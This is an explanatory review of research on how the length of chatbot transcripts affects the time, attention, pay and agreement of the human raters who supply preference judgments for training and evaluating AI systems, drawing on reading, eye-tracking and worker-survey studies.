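# How Transcript Length Changes the Quality of Human Preference Judgments

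## What does a rater do with a long conversation, and how is the quality of the judgment measured?

A rater is a person who judges a chatbot's replies. The rater usually reads a transcript, the written record of a conversation between a user and an AI system, and picks the better of two possible replies. Each message in the transcript is called a turn, and the rater's choice is called a preference judgment. Developers collect tens of thousands of these judgments to train chatbots and to compare one chatbot with another.

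Human preference rating was developed on short exchanges. Conversations can now run to dozens of turns, and AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, can produce even longer transcripts. A rater who must read ten thousand words before choosing may not judge as reliably as one who reads three hundred. Few experiments have varied transcript length while holding everything else constant, so much of the evidence comes from related fields such as reading and survey research.

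### From a pick to a reward model

The main training method that uses these judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps. Developers first collect judgments from people. They then fit a reward model, a separate model that takes in a piece of text and returns a number, to imitate those judgments. Finally, they train the chatbot to produce text that the reward model scores highly.

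*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and influential example of how these judgments are collected. Raters chatted with a model about anything they liked. At each of the model's turns, they saw two replies and chose the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. A conversation typically yielded about four comparisons. Raters also marked how strong each preference was, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally.

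To turn picks into scores, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In words: the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the gap between A's score and B's score. In symbols, with r for the score:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of one gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual picks as probable as possible. In *MUSIC*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the same objective for whole conversations, with r scoring an entire transcript. The formula doesn't include length, so a pick made after 200 words counts the same as one made after 20,000. A wrong pick also counts the same as a correct one, and it pushes the scores in the wrong direction.

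A pick is also only relative. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the chosen reply is better than the others on the screen, but that all of them may be incorrect.

### Three tasks that share a name

"Judging a long transcript" can mean at least three jobs.

Most commonly, the rater reads a conversation up to the user's latest message and then compares two candidate replies to it. Li and colleagues observe that the widely used datasets consist mostly of single-turn pairs, or of longer conversations that differ only in the final turn. In one large collection, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the history averaged 3.5 turns and 2,638 characters, and each reply averaged 1,695 characters. That is about 440 words of history and 280 words per reply, at roughly six characters per English word, counting the space. The researchers capped the history at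 2,000 words. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cut every conversation in its automated chatbot comparisons down to the user's first message.

Comparing two whole conversations takes more work. *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) showed raters two complete dialogues side by side and asked them to judge one speaker in each and ignore the other. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) had 23,404 people talk to two models at once for a median of six turns. Every message went to both models to keep the conversations comparable. In separate conversations, if one model answers briefly and the other gives a tutorial, the user's next questions will differ. These participants had also written half the transcript themselves, so they had less to read than an outsider would.

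The rater's remaining task is to score one conversation on its own. For *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple LLM Judges* (2025), five researchers rated 600 everyday dialogues of 2 to 10 turns on ten qualities and then overall.

The reading loads diverge quickly as the history grows. The table holds the final reply at 280 words, as in the collection by Wang and colleagues, and varies the length of the history before it. The 440-word column matches their average, and the 2,000-word column matches their cap. The last column represents a hypothetical long transcript.

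| Task | 440-word history | 2,000-word history | 10,000-word history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring one conversation | 720 words | 2,280 words | 10,280 words |
| Comparing two replies after a shared history | 1,000 words | 2,560 words | 10,560 words |
| Comparing two whole conversations | 1,440 words | 4,560 words | 20,560 words |

When two replies follow a shared history, the text that differs is always 560 words, which is over half the reading at the average length and about 5% in the long case. So a rater can skip the history, read the two replies, and still give an answer that looks sensible. A rater comparing two whole conversations has no such obvious place to look, because the difference may be anywhere, and has to remember the first conversation while reading the second. Raters may also have background material to read. For *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) asked raters to compare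 pairs of customer-service conversations and gave them the company policy that the agent was supposed to follow. Those policies ran from 926 to 3,715 words.

The choice of rating task can change the result even when the chatbots stay the same. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, tested several methods on conversations of six messages per speaker. In one comparison, raters who chose between replies while chatting favoured a chatbot trained on dialogue over one without that training in 93% of conversations, going by the majority of turns. Raters who read finished transcripts of other people's chats favoured it 70% of the time. The researchers suspect that a reply that makes no sense in context stands out more to someone in the middle of a conversation than to someone reading it afterwards. Comparing whole conversations tended to work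 better when differences emerged only over several turns. The conversations were only twelve short messages long, so the study shows that the tasks aren't interchangeable, but not how much their results would differ on long transcripts.

Item length, the amount of text behind one judgment, differs from task length, the number of judgments a person makes in one sitting. In the study by Chang and colleagues, the items were long and each rater had 75 pairs to judge, with breaks allowed. A rater may judge a 10,000-word transcript badly because of its length or because it is the fortieth that day. Evidence about a long series of short questions bears directly only on the effect of task length.

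### Agreement, and how much of it is luck

There is usually no answer key for which reply is better, so developers check whether raters agree with one another. Raw agreement is the share of items on which two people make the same pick. Bai and colleagues found that their researchers agreed with the raters on about 63% of some 320 examples, and called this poor.

It is poorer than it sounds, because two people flipping coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

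κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each person picks each side half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. Agreement of 63% then gives (0.63 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.26, which is about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Kappa depends heavily on how often raters would agree by chance. If both raters pick the left-hand reply 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% of items by chance, and 85% agreement would yield a kappa of only 0.17. This is one reason to shuffle which reply appears on which side. Adding options lowers chance agreement, so the same raw agreement yields a higher kappa. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) mentions a project in which researchers agreed about 60% of the time when choosing among four options, where chance agreement is 25%. Their kappa was therefore about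 0.47, whereas 60% agreement on two balanced options would give 0.20.

Chang and colleagues report that raters agreed on whole conversations 67.6% of the time on average, with an average kappa of 0.35. Kappa ranged from 0.12 to 0.63 between pairs of raters, though all six raters worked at the same company, had relevant technical experience and had read the same guidelines.

A published kappa also depends on what the researchers discarded before computing it. Wang and colleagues report 0.89, using a weighted version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. But they gathered three to five judgments per item, kept the three that agreed most, and discarded items on which even those three were far apart. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a study of disagreement, gives weighted kappas of 0.27 and 0.39 for two other preference datasets. Filtering like Wang's is a reasonable way to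 clean training data, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a similar practice, in which five raters judge each pair and the label comes from the three who agree most. But such filtering makes kappa nearly useless for detecting a length problem. If long transcripts produce more disagreement, the filter removes that disagreement and the reported kappa hardly changes.

### Agreeing and being wrong

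Raters can agree perfectly and still make invalid judgments, meaning judgments that don't track the quality they are supposed to measure. For example, a user might mention a nut allergy in the fourth message of a sixty-turn conversation and ask for a dessert at the end. Reply A is a warm, neatly formatted almond cake recipe, and reply B is a plain recipe without nuts. Nine raters who read only the last screen of text could all pick A, and a reward model trained on their judgments would learn to favor a reply that could put the user in hospital.

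Skimming means quickly reading only parts of a text to get the gist. Satisficing, a term from research on decisions and surveys, means settling for an answer that seems good enough instead of working to find the best one. A rater can satisfice without skimming, by reading every word and then going with a first impression. Either habit makes agreement statistics least reliable when raters share it, which they have reason to do. Casper and colleagues note that developers often pay per example, which rewards cutting corners, and that mistakes can be correlated across raters. Bai and colleagues did not expect their raters to do much fact-checking, and the raters often preferred replies containing broken web links, which look like evidence to anyone who doesn't click on them.

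Careful raters can also make the same mistake. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". That rater will look consistent while measuring the wrong thing. Li and colleagues tested several wordings of a question about which speaker was more interesting, using the same pair of conversations each time. Depending on the wording, between 69.6% and 86.7% of raters gave the most popular answer. They chose the wordings with the highest agreement, but warned that this doesn't guarantee raters understood the question as intended.

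### What more raters can fix

The standard remedy for unreliable raters is to use several and average them. The Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, predicts how much this helps. Let ρ be the reliability of a single rater, meaning the share of variation in the ratings that comes from stable differences between items and not from one person's slips and quirks. For k raters:

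pooled reliability = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.30 and nine raters, the reliability of the pooled judgment is 2.7 / 3.4, or about 0.79. Three raters would reach 0.56 and five would reach 0.68. To produce one label comparing two replies after a 10,000-word history, nine raters would have to read about 95,000 words in total. Casper and colleagues describe a similar trade-off, in which developers with a fixed budget must choose between better feedback and including long conversations.

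The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent, so that they cancel when ratings are averaged. Errors that raters share remain in the average. Suppose that half of the variation raters share comes from real quality and half from a confident tone. With nine raters, the average has a reliability of 0.79, but only about 0.40 of its variation reflects quality. With a hundred raters, reliability rises to 0.98, but the part reflecting quality rises only to 0.49.

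### Why length is hard to isolate

The effect of length is hard to isolate by sorting existing judgments by transcript length and checking whether kappa falls, because long conversations differ from short ones in many other ways. In the data from Wang and colleagues, the coding items have the longest histories and replies, and they also have the highest agreement, at 0.897. The multilingual items are the shortest and have the lowest agreement, at 0.857. Greater length presumably didn't raise agreement. Different companies supplied the raters for the two groups, the coding raters had professional software experience, and all the figures come after filtering.

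The gap in quality between the two options can affect agreement more than any other factor. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) reports kappas of 0.71 to 0.86 for whole agent records, at least double the average that Chang and colleagues found. But each of its pairs contains a strong record and a lower-ranked one, which makes the choice easier. Poor responses can also make a conversation longer, because the user keeps trying when the chatbot keeps failing.

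The cleaner experiment keeps the two final replies the same and varies how much of the history different raters see. Even then, shortening the history can also remove information the rater needs. Without the first ten messages of the dessert conversation, the rater has less to read but doesn't know about the allergy, so the almond cake reasonably looks like the better answer.

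## Does the time raters spend keep pace with length?

A rater who reads a whole transcript needs time in proportion to its length. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies of silent reading and found that adults read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most people between 175 and 300. At the average speed, every extra 100 words should add about 25 seconds to the reading time.

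Reading two transcripts of 3,000 words each takes about 25 minutes. A rater who spends seven minutes on the pair has time to read about 1,670 words, or 28% of the text. Covering all of it in seven minutes would require 857 words a minute, which is faster than the 650 that the reading researcher Ronald Carver gave for scanning, or looking for particular words without following the text.

Comparing two short replies after a 10,000-word history takes about 44 minutes of reading, and comparing two whole conversations of that length takes nearly an hour and a half. If nine raters judge the two replies, one label takes almost seven hours of reading in total.

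This arithmetic assumes that people keep the same pace through a long text. Brysbaert suspected that people might read faster on short tests, since they only have to keep up the pace for a minute or so, but found no sign of this. Some of the studies had people read for an hour, or about 14,000 words, so the assumption is reasonable for long transcripts too.

The figure of 238 words a minute is less certain for other reasons. Most participants were university students reading in their first language. Difficult prose also slows people down. In one experiment, people read easy passages at 262 words a minute and hard ones at 182. In another study, participants who expected to answer questions without looking back slowed to 93 words a minute. That is probably too slow for raters, who can scroll back, though comparing two whole conversations still requires remembering much of the first. Raters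 can safely read faster when a reply mostly repeats the one beside it. So 25 seconds per 100 words is a rough estimate for full reading, and a careful rater could take more or less time.

### What the logs show

Some researchers log how long raters spend on each item. The logged time is an upper limit on reading time, because the rater may have spent part of it on something else. Brysbaert describes an experiment in which students took 34 minutes to read a textbook chapter under observation and 69 minutes at home, with no difference in comprehension. Researchers need other methods, such as eye or mouse tracking, to find out which words a rater looked at.

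CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, had raters compare pairs of long answers to questions about a document. Simply choosing between the two answers took 419 seconds on average, after the researchers removed outlying times. When raters also highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons, the task took 455 seconds. The researchers say the difference is small because choosing already required reading both answers carefully. That is plausible but probably incomplete, because raters marked about ten passages and ticked about forty boxes per pair, which is a lot to do in 36 extra seconds. Marking passages may have made the final choice quicker.

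The raters highlighted about 415 words per answer, so a pair of answers had at least 830 words unless the highlights overlapped. A person can read about 1,660 words in 419 seconds, so these raters had time to read everything if the pairs were no longer than that.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) gives firmer word counts. Seven students of English and psychology compared 60 pairs of AI-written short stories, answering six questions about each pair. The two stories in a pair totaled about 1,070 words on average. An earlier version of the paper gives the median time across all ratings as 5.2 minutes, with individual raters' medians ranging from 1.8 to 7.0 minutes.

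The last column below shows how fast raters would have read if they had spent all the logged time reading. They also had to think and answer, so they must have read faster than that if they read every word.

| Task | Words per pair | Time | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, fastest rater | 1,070 | 108 seconds | 594 |
| Stories, all ratings | 1,070 | 312 seconds | 206 |
| Stories, slowest rater | 1,070 | 418 seconds | 154 |
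| Long answers, plain choice | at least 830 | 419 seconds | at least 119 |
| Long answers, with highlighting | at least 830 | 455 seconds | at least 109 |

The typical time spent on a story rating is consistent with reading both stories in full. At Brysbaert's average of 260 words a minute for fiction, the two stories take a little over four minutes to read, which leaves about a minute for the six questions.

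The fastest rater is harder to explain. If each question took only five seconds, the rater had 78 seconds left for the stories, which implies a reading speed of 823 words a minute. The researchers kept this rater's judgments because the rater was a professional reader, worked at a steady pace, and had little effect on the overall result when removed. These reasons don't show that the rater read the stories, since someone can skim at a steady pace and a rater who picked at random would also have had little effect. If one of the seven raters had split 50–50, removing that rater would have changed the reasoning models' overall 55.2% share of the votes by less than a percentage point.

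Both studies suggest that raters can spend enough time to read roughly a thousand words. Neither varied length systematically, so they don't show how that time changes as the text grows, and a long chatbot transcript can be ten times the size of these items. A developer could find out by logging the time, word count and number of turns for every item, then calculating how many more seconds each rater spends per 100 extra words. A result near 25 would be consistent with full reading, while a result near zero would mean that raters spend about the same time on every transcript. Word count matters more than turn count here, since a turn can be one word or several pages.

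### A comparison from web browsing

In 2005, Harald Weinreich and colleagues recorded everything 25 people did in their browsers during ordinary use. Nielsen (2008) analysed 45,237 of those page views in *How Little Do Users Read?*, after removing visits of under four seconds or over ten minutes and pages with almost no text. The average visit lasted about 25 seconds plus 4.4 seconds for every 100 words on the page. Full reading would add 25 seconds per 100 words, so the extra time visitors spent on longer pages was less than a fifth of what they needed to read the extra words.

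A 300-word page therefore got about 38 seconds, enough to read half of it at 238 words a minute. A 1,200-word page, four times as long, got only about twice the time, 78 seconds, which is enough to read roughly a quarter of it. These shares are upper limits, because visitors also spent time on menus and pictures.

Nielsen's headline estimate is that people have time to read at most 28% of the words during an average visit to a page of 593 words. That figure fits a reading speed of about 200 words a minute. At the 250 words a minute that Nielsen assumes elsewhere in the article, the same formula gives 36%, which still leaves most of the page unread.

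Browsing is still a weak guide to paid rating. A person looking for a train time can leave after finding it, whereas a rater has to judge the whole text and may lose work for getting it wrong. The web data also compare different pages, not shorter and longer versions of the same page, and long pages may interest their visitors less. Nielsen's formula covers only pages of 30 to 1,250 words, because reading times became erratic beyond that range, so applying it to a 10,000-word transcript would be guesswork. The browsing data do show that time can rise with length but much more slowly, so a developer can't take longer rating times on longer transcripts as proof that raters are reading them in full.

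### What flat pay does to the hourly rate

Many raters have a financial reason not to spend proportionally more time on longer transcripts. If pay per item is fixed, a rater who reads every word earns less per hour as transcripts get longer.

The story study paid each rater $100 for 60 pairs, or $1.67 a pair. Based on median times, the fastest rater earned about $56 an hour and the slowest about $14. The table below uses the same $1.67 rate for comparing two 280-word replies after histories of different lengths, and includes one minute for the decision.

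| Length of history | Total reading | Time per item | Hourly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 440 words | 1,000 words | 5.2 minutes | $19.22 |
| 2,000 words | 2,560 words | 11.8 minutes | $8.51 |
| 10,000 words | 10,560 words | 45.4 minutes | $2.20 |

A rater who wants to keep earning $19 an hour can spend only 5.2 minutes on each item. For the item with the longest history, that is enough time to read the two replies and about 440 of the history's 10,000 words. The developer would have to raise the pay for that item to about $14.50 for a rater to read all of it and still earn $19 an hour.

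Developers who pay per task can easily offer $2.20 an hour without realizing it. The Nation gives the example of a $50 assignment that could take six hours or sixteen, which works out to $8.33 or $3.13 an hour. Employers who have never done the task may underestimate how long it takes.

Pay doesn't determine how people work. Most of the story raters took long enough to read the stories, although the flat fee rewarded hurrying. Some hurrying may also be harmless. Brysbaert mentions experiments in which rewards led people to read faster without losing much comprehension. But reading a little faster can't make up for a ninefold difference in the time required.

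### Timers and target times

Companies that pay raters by the hour often set a time for each task, so raters may still feel pressure to rush even though reading slowly doesn't lower their hourly pay.

Google's contractors have described several such limits. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* cites a Bloomberg report that raters of Bard, now Gemini, sometimes had as little as three minutes for an answer. That is enough time to read about 710 words, but not to check them. A Guardian article reposted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) describes a rater for the contractor GlobalLogic whose time limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15. In those 15 minutes, she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each, sometimes more.

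Reading two 500-word responses would take just over four minutes, so the shorter 15-minute timer mainly reduced the time left for fact-checking. But reading a 3,000-word transcript would take nearly 13 of those 15 minutes, and a 10,000-word transcript would take longer than even the original 30 minutes.

Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports that GlobalLogic raters earn $16 to $21 an hour. It also quotes Google telling the Guardian that the ratings help measure how well its systems work but don't directly affect its models. If so, rushed ratings would distort Google's quality measurements more than its training data.

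*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, provides the broadest evidence on time targets. They surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Of those surveyed, 69% had to meet "average estimated times" for their tasks, and more than half of that group felt the times were often too short for accurate work. The organizations recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints may be overrepresented. The sample also includes content moderators and others who don't rate chatbots. The percentages are a poor estimate for raters in general, but the interviews show how the targets work.

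A worker at the contractor Telus said that raters might have a target of five minutes to review a three-hour video, and that anyone who took ten minutes would be paid for five. Such a rule turns an hourly wage into a flat fee per item. At $15 an hour, the survey's median, a worker with a five-minute target receives $1.25 regardless of the item's length, and one who takes ten minutes earns $7.50 an hour. A former worker on the rating platform Outlier described having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. On some Outlier projects, a task expired at its maximum time and the worker received nothing.

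An average time target can be fair for a batch as a whole but far too short for its longest items, which gives raters a reason to avoid them. In a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, more than 60% of respondents said they at least occasionally skipped or escalated tasks because the target was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. The survey doesn't break these figures down by length, but if raters tend to skip the longest transcripts, those transcripts will end up with the raters most willing to rush.

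## How much of the text do raters read?

Eye and mouse tracking can show which parts of a transcript a rater read, which logged times can't. Researchers can use the tracking data to calculate word coverage, the share of words in a text that a reader looked at long enough to read.

Even careful readers don't reach 100% word coverage. The eyes move in jumps, separated by brief pauses called fixations. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) notes that many words get one fixation, some get several and some get none. Readers often skip short, predictable words such as "a" and "the" without losing anything, so word coverage of 60% doesn't mean a reader missed 40% of the content.

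### Judging replies through a blur

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (De Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) describes PreferRead, which the researchers believe is the first study of how raters read. Three raters judged each of 1,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness data of Bai and colleagues. The screen showed the conversation so far, which the researchers call the prompt, with the two replies below it. Everything was blurry except a small area around the mouse pointer, so raters had to move the pointer along the lines to read. A word counted as read if the pointer rested on it for at least 160 milliseconds.

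The 300 raters were native English speakers who each judged ten pairs. Items averaged 356 words, with 84 in the prompt, 142 in the reply the rater chose and 130 in the one the rater rejected. The researchers left out the longest tenth of the items to reduce the raters' workload, and the longest item they kept had 825 words.

On average, raters covered 55% of the words in the replies and 59% of the words in the prompt. They rarely skipped words at the beginning of a reply, but they skipped more as it went on. Skipping words like "a" and "the" can't explain the increase, because those words are presumably about as common at the end of a reply as at the start. Some raters evidently made up their minds before they finished reading.

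Raters also skipped more words in the reply they rejected, although it was slightly shorter on average. The size of the difference is unclear. De Langis and colleagues report averages of 21.71 for rejected replies and 15.63 for chosen ones but don't define the unit, and neither figure fits with 55% coverage, which would leave about 60 words uncovered in each reply. Raters may stop reading a reply because it is bad, or they may prefer the other reply partly because they read more of it.

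Raters re-read something in 54% of trials. They returned to the reply they eventually chose in 38.4% of trials, to the rejected reply in 25.4% and to the prompt in 26.1%. Among raters who re-read anything, 74% returned to their chosen reply last, which the researchers interpret as a final check. Raters never looked back at the conversation in almost three quarters of trials, which is reasonable when it is 84 words long and easy to remember. A rater with 10,000 words of history would have much more to forget and would need longer to find the right place again.

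The blur may have changed how people read. *Modeling Bottom-up Information Quality during Language Processing* (2025) uses the same mouse technique and cites evidence that the reading times it produces correlate strongly with those from eye tracking. But psychologists had mostly used the technique on one or two sentences at a time. Of the 20 people who commented on the mouse tracking in a pilot for PreferRead, seven disliked it because it slowed them down and eight liked it, some because they felt it helped them focus. The blur could have lowered coverage by making each word more work to read, or raised it by keeping people's attention on the text.

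### Why coverage didn't predict agreement

The raters in PreferRead agreed only modestly. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much like kappa, was 0.25. For an evenly balanced choice between two replies, that means two raters agreed about 62% of the time.

De Langis and colleagues compared pairs of raters who agreed on an item with pairs who disagreed.

| Measure | Raters who agreed | Raters who disagreed |
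|---|---|---|
| Word coverage | 58% | 57% |
| Reading time per word | 315 milliseconds | 338 milliseconds |
| Moves between prompt and replies | 2.42 | 2.56 |

The difference in coverage could easily be due to chance, but the other two differences were statistically significant. The raters who disagreed covered about the same share of the words as those who agreed, and read about 7% more slowly. If disagreement came mainly from careless reading, they should have covered fewer words and spent less time on each.

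One explanation is that raters can often tell which of two short replies is better before reaching the end, so the skipped words didn't matter. The researchers conclude that skimming doesn't necessarily harm the quality of judgments, but they measured quality by agreement, which doesn't detect mistakes that raters share. Since skipping clustered near the ends of replies, all three raters could have missed the same error there.

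The average may also hide two opposite effects that cancel out. De Langis and colleagues point out that low coverage can come from carelessness or from an easy choice, as when one reply is plainly inferior. Raters should disagree more often when they are careless and agree more often when the choice is easy. Researchers could check this by analyzing pairs with an obvious winner separately from the rest.

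Raters with equal coverage may also have read different words. Of the words that either rater in a pair focused on, both focused on 16% when the raters agreed and 13% when they disagreed, a difference that wasn't significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. These percentages must have been based on a narrower set of words than the coverage figure, because two raters who each covered a random 57% of the words would have about 40% in common by this measure. The difference is at most a hint that which words people read matters more than how many.

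Raters who disagreed most likely read more slowly because the items were hard, either because the text was difficult or because the two replies were close in quality. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* summarises research finding that people usually read difficult text more slowly and skip fewer words. Raters who disagreed were slower but didn't skip fewer words, so difficult text doesn't fully explain the pattern. A close choice fits better, because a rater who can't decide will look back and forth, take longer and then pick almost arbitrarily. Raters who disagreed did go back and forth between the replies more often.

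Some evidence seems to count against this. Raters didn't re-read more when the two replies were similar in meaning, though we might expect similar replies to be harder to choose between. But similarity in meaning is a poor measure of how close a choice is, since two replies can recommend different recipes and be equally helpful. Re-reading in general was also more common among raters who agreed. Perhaps re-reading once to check helps, and only repeated re-reading is a sign of indecision.

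Another possibility is that some raters are slow on every item and also less reliable. Slower reading goes with weaker reading skills as well as with harder text. The comparison of group averages can't separate these explanations, but the PreferRead data could help, because each item had three raters and each rater had ten items. When two raters agreed and the third didn't, researchers could check whether the third was slower than the other two and slower than usual for that person. In the meantime, developers shouldn't treat slow reading as a cause of bad judgments or try to raise agreement by hurrying raters.

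The finding about coverage also may not hold for long transcripts. A rater who covers 57% of a 356-word item leaves about 150 words uncovered, many of them unimportant. The same coverage of a 10,000-word transcript would leave 4,300 words uncovered, enough to include entire turns.

### The opening gets the most attention

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded people reading replies in their own conversations with chatbots. For the dataset, IFLLM, 59 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers asked 1,336 questions about topics from Wikipedia. Each worker asked at least three questions per topic and either scored a single reply or compared two side by side. Software used the workers' webcams to estimate, about ten times a second, where they were looking, and also logged their mouse activity.

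People quickly reached the end of a short reply and then went back over it. With a longer reply, they moved through the text more gradually and spent more of their time on the early part. This matches the late skipping in PreferRead, although the method was different and these readers had written the questions themselves.

Raters vary a lot around the average. When Chang, Gomez and colleagues grouped the gaze recordings by shape, they found that some people read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and went back, and some barely read the reply. The last group remained even after the researchers removed workers who seemed inattentive, so it may be larger in ordinary rating work.

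People were also more likely to prefer a reply the further they read into it. As with the skipping in PreferRead, they may have kept reading because they liked the reply, or liked it because they read more of it.

The recordings have several weaknesses. Webcams are much less precise than laboratory eye trackers, and the researchers accepted workers whose calibration was at least 70% accurate. They also told workers to move the mouse to where they were looking, so mouse position matched reading more closely than it normally would. Workers had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic, which may have discouraged some from rushing.

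In this study, a "long" reply is one that a person has to scroll through. The conversations had several turns, but the researchers analysed each question and answer separately, so their results don't show whether people read less of each reply as a conversation went on.

A different experiment suggests that earlier turns in a conversation can affect how people review a later reply. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), some participants answered clarifying questions from the chatbot before it replied. They spent less time reviewing the reply than participants who answered none, who averaged 80.7 seconds. They also spent no longer on replies that broke one of the user's requirements than on replies that met them all. The questions may have made people trust the reply more. The researchers measured time rather than how much of the text participants read, so participants may have read just as many words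 but faster. A few clarifying questions also aren't comparable to a long transcript.

### Do people read bad replies differently?

In PreferRead, raters skipped more of the replies they rejected. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) at first seems to show the opposite. Its participants spent more time per word, and made more fixations per word, on rejected replies than on chosen ones. The study used an eye tracker to follow 24 people reading 720 replies in a laboratory. Participants read and rated one reply, then a second, and then chose between them.

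The difference in reading time was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. It was slightly larger, about a quarter, for replies on which the participants were unanimous.

The two findings are compatible. A reader may slow down at a strange or confusing sentence and then skip the rest of the reply. In the PreferRead data, one rater lingered on a claim that mayonnaise is used as a weapon, in a reply about flavouring beef patties, but still chose that reply. The setups also differed. PreferRead showed both replies on the screen together, so a rater could abandon one for the other, while the laboratory participants read their first reply before they had anything to compare it with.

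The two studies also define "chosen" and "rejected" differently. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used the labels from the original dataset, not the choices of the people whose eyes they tracked. Their result therefore shows how people read replies that earlier raters had liked less, some of which the participants may have preferred.

Length may explain part of the difference in time per word. The chosen replies were longer, and readers may spend less time on each word of a longer text whatever its quality. The chosen replies also had longer words, which normally take more time to read, so word length can't explain the shorter time per word. The researchers didn't separate the effect of a reply's length from the effect of its quality.

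Participants in this study did not fixate on about 51% of the words, even though the replies averaged only 58 words, everyone had a master's degree, and they were reading in a laboratory. The 55% coverage in PreferRead, where replies were longer, is therefore not in itself a sign of bad work. But this study used only texts that fit on the display, so it did not test what happens when a rater has to scroll through thousands of words.

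### When a skimmer moves on

*Text Skimming* (Duggan and Payne, 2009) provides the closest evidence on longer texts. It reports four experiments, each with 32 students, using two magazine articles of a little over 3,000 words, one on hypnosis and one on attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. Readers had just over five minutes per article. To finish, they would have needed to read 600 words a minute. At a normal 238 words a minute, they had time for about 40% of the article.

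In the first experiment, each student skimmed one article freely and read only the first or second half of the other at normal speed. The students then judged whether statements about the whole article were true or false. Some statements covered important points, some minor details, and some required an inference from the text. The table shows how often students accepted the true and the false statements.

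| Type of statement | Skimmed, true | Skimmed, false | Read half, true | Read half, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important points | 83% | 28% | 67% | 29% |
| Minor details | 70% | 40% | 61% | 32% |
| Inferences | 77% | 31% | 68% | 27% |

Skimming clearly helped with important points. For minor details, it made readers more likely to accept both true and false statements, so they were hardly better at telling the two apart. This tendency to say "true" also appeared in one of the other three experiments. It could matter for rating, because a chatbot's reply may include a plausible but false claim about something the user said earlier.

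Duggan and Payne explain skimming with a simple model:

1. The reader starts at the top of a passage, usually a paragraph, and keeps a rough sense of how much useful information each further line adds.
2. The reader has a minimum rate of gain in mind. The less time there is for the amount of text, the higher that minimum.
3. When the gain drops below the minimum, the reader leaves the passage and jumps to the start of the next one.
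4. The reader repeats this until the time runs out.

This is a form of satisficing. Eye tracking in the second experiment confirmed the model's prediction that skimmers spend more time on the first half of a paragraph than on the second. Skimmers also spent more time on paragraphs near the top of a page and on earlier pages of an article.

A reader who applied the same minimum everywhere might treat every page alike, so the preference for early pages needs further explanation. Duggan and Payne suggest that later text often repeats what the reader already knows and that writers tend to put important information first. Readers may judge pages and sections as well as paragraphs, and raise their minimum for the rest of a section after a dull start.

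The model doesn't explain how people sense their rate of gain. In *Discretionary Task Interleaving*, Payne, Duggan and Neth studied a simpler version of the problem. People made words from two sets of letters and could switch between the sets whenever they liked. They spent more time on the set that yielded more words, but they waited longer after their last word before leaving the less productive set. At least in a word puzzle, people can evidently direct their time toward the more productive task without following a precise rule.

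It is less clear that skimmers can find the important parts of a text. In the second experiment, some students could see only the first half of every paragraph and others only the second half. Both groups remembered about as much as the skimmers, so the advantage in the first experiment may have come from sampling the whole article rather than from picking out the important parts. *Skim reading by satisficing* (Duggan and Payne, 2011), a later analysis of the same eye movements, found that skimmers did pay more attention to the most important information, and that this improved their memory. Skimmers probably sample the whole text and also pick out some of the important parts.

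The advantage of skimming also depends on how readers can move around the text. In one experiment, the advantage disappeared when the researchers arranged the article like a website in which readers could move only up and down between menu levels. It returned when the researchers added links between pages on the same topic. A rating screen that hides earlier turns behind buttons could also make skimming less effective.

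### What this predicts for a long transcript

At 238 words a minute, a rater who spends eight minutes on a conversation of 60 turns averaging 100 words each can read about 1,900 of the 6,000 words, or 32%. The model predicts that the rater will read the first lines of many turns, stop reading the longest and most repetitive ones, and spend less time on each turn as the conversation goes on.

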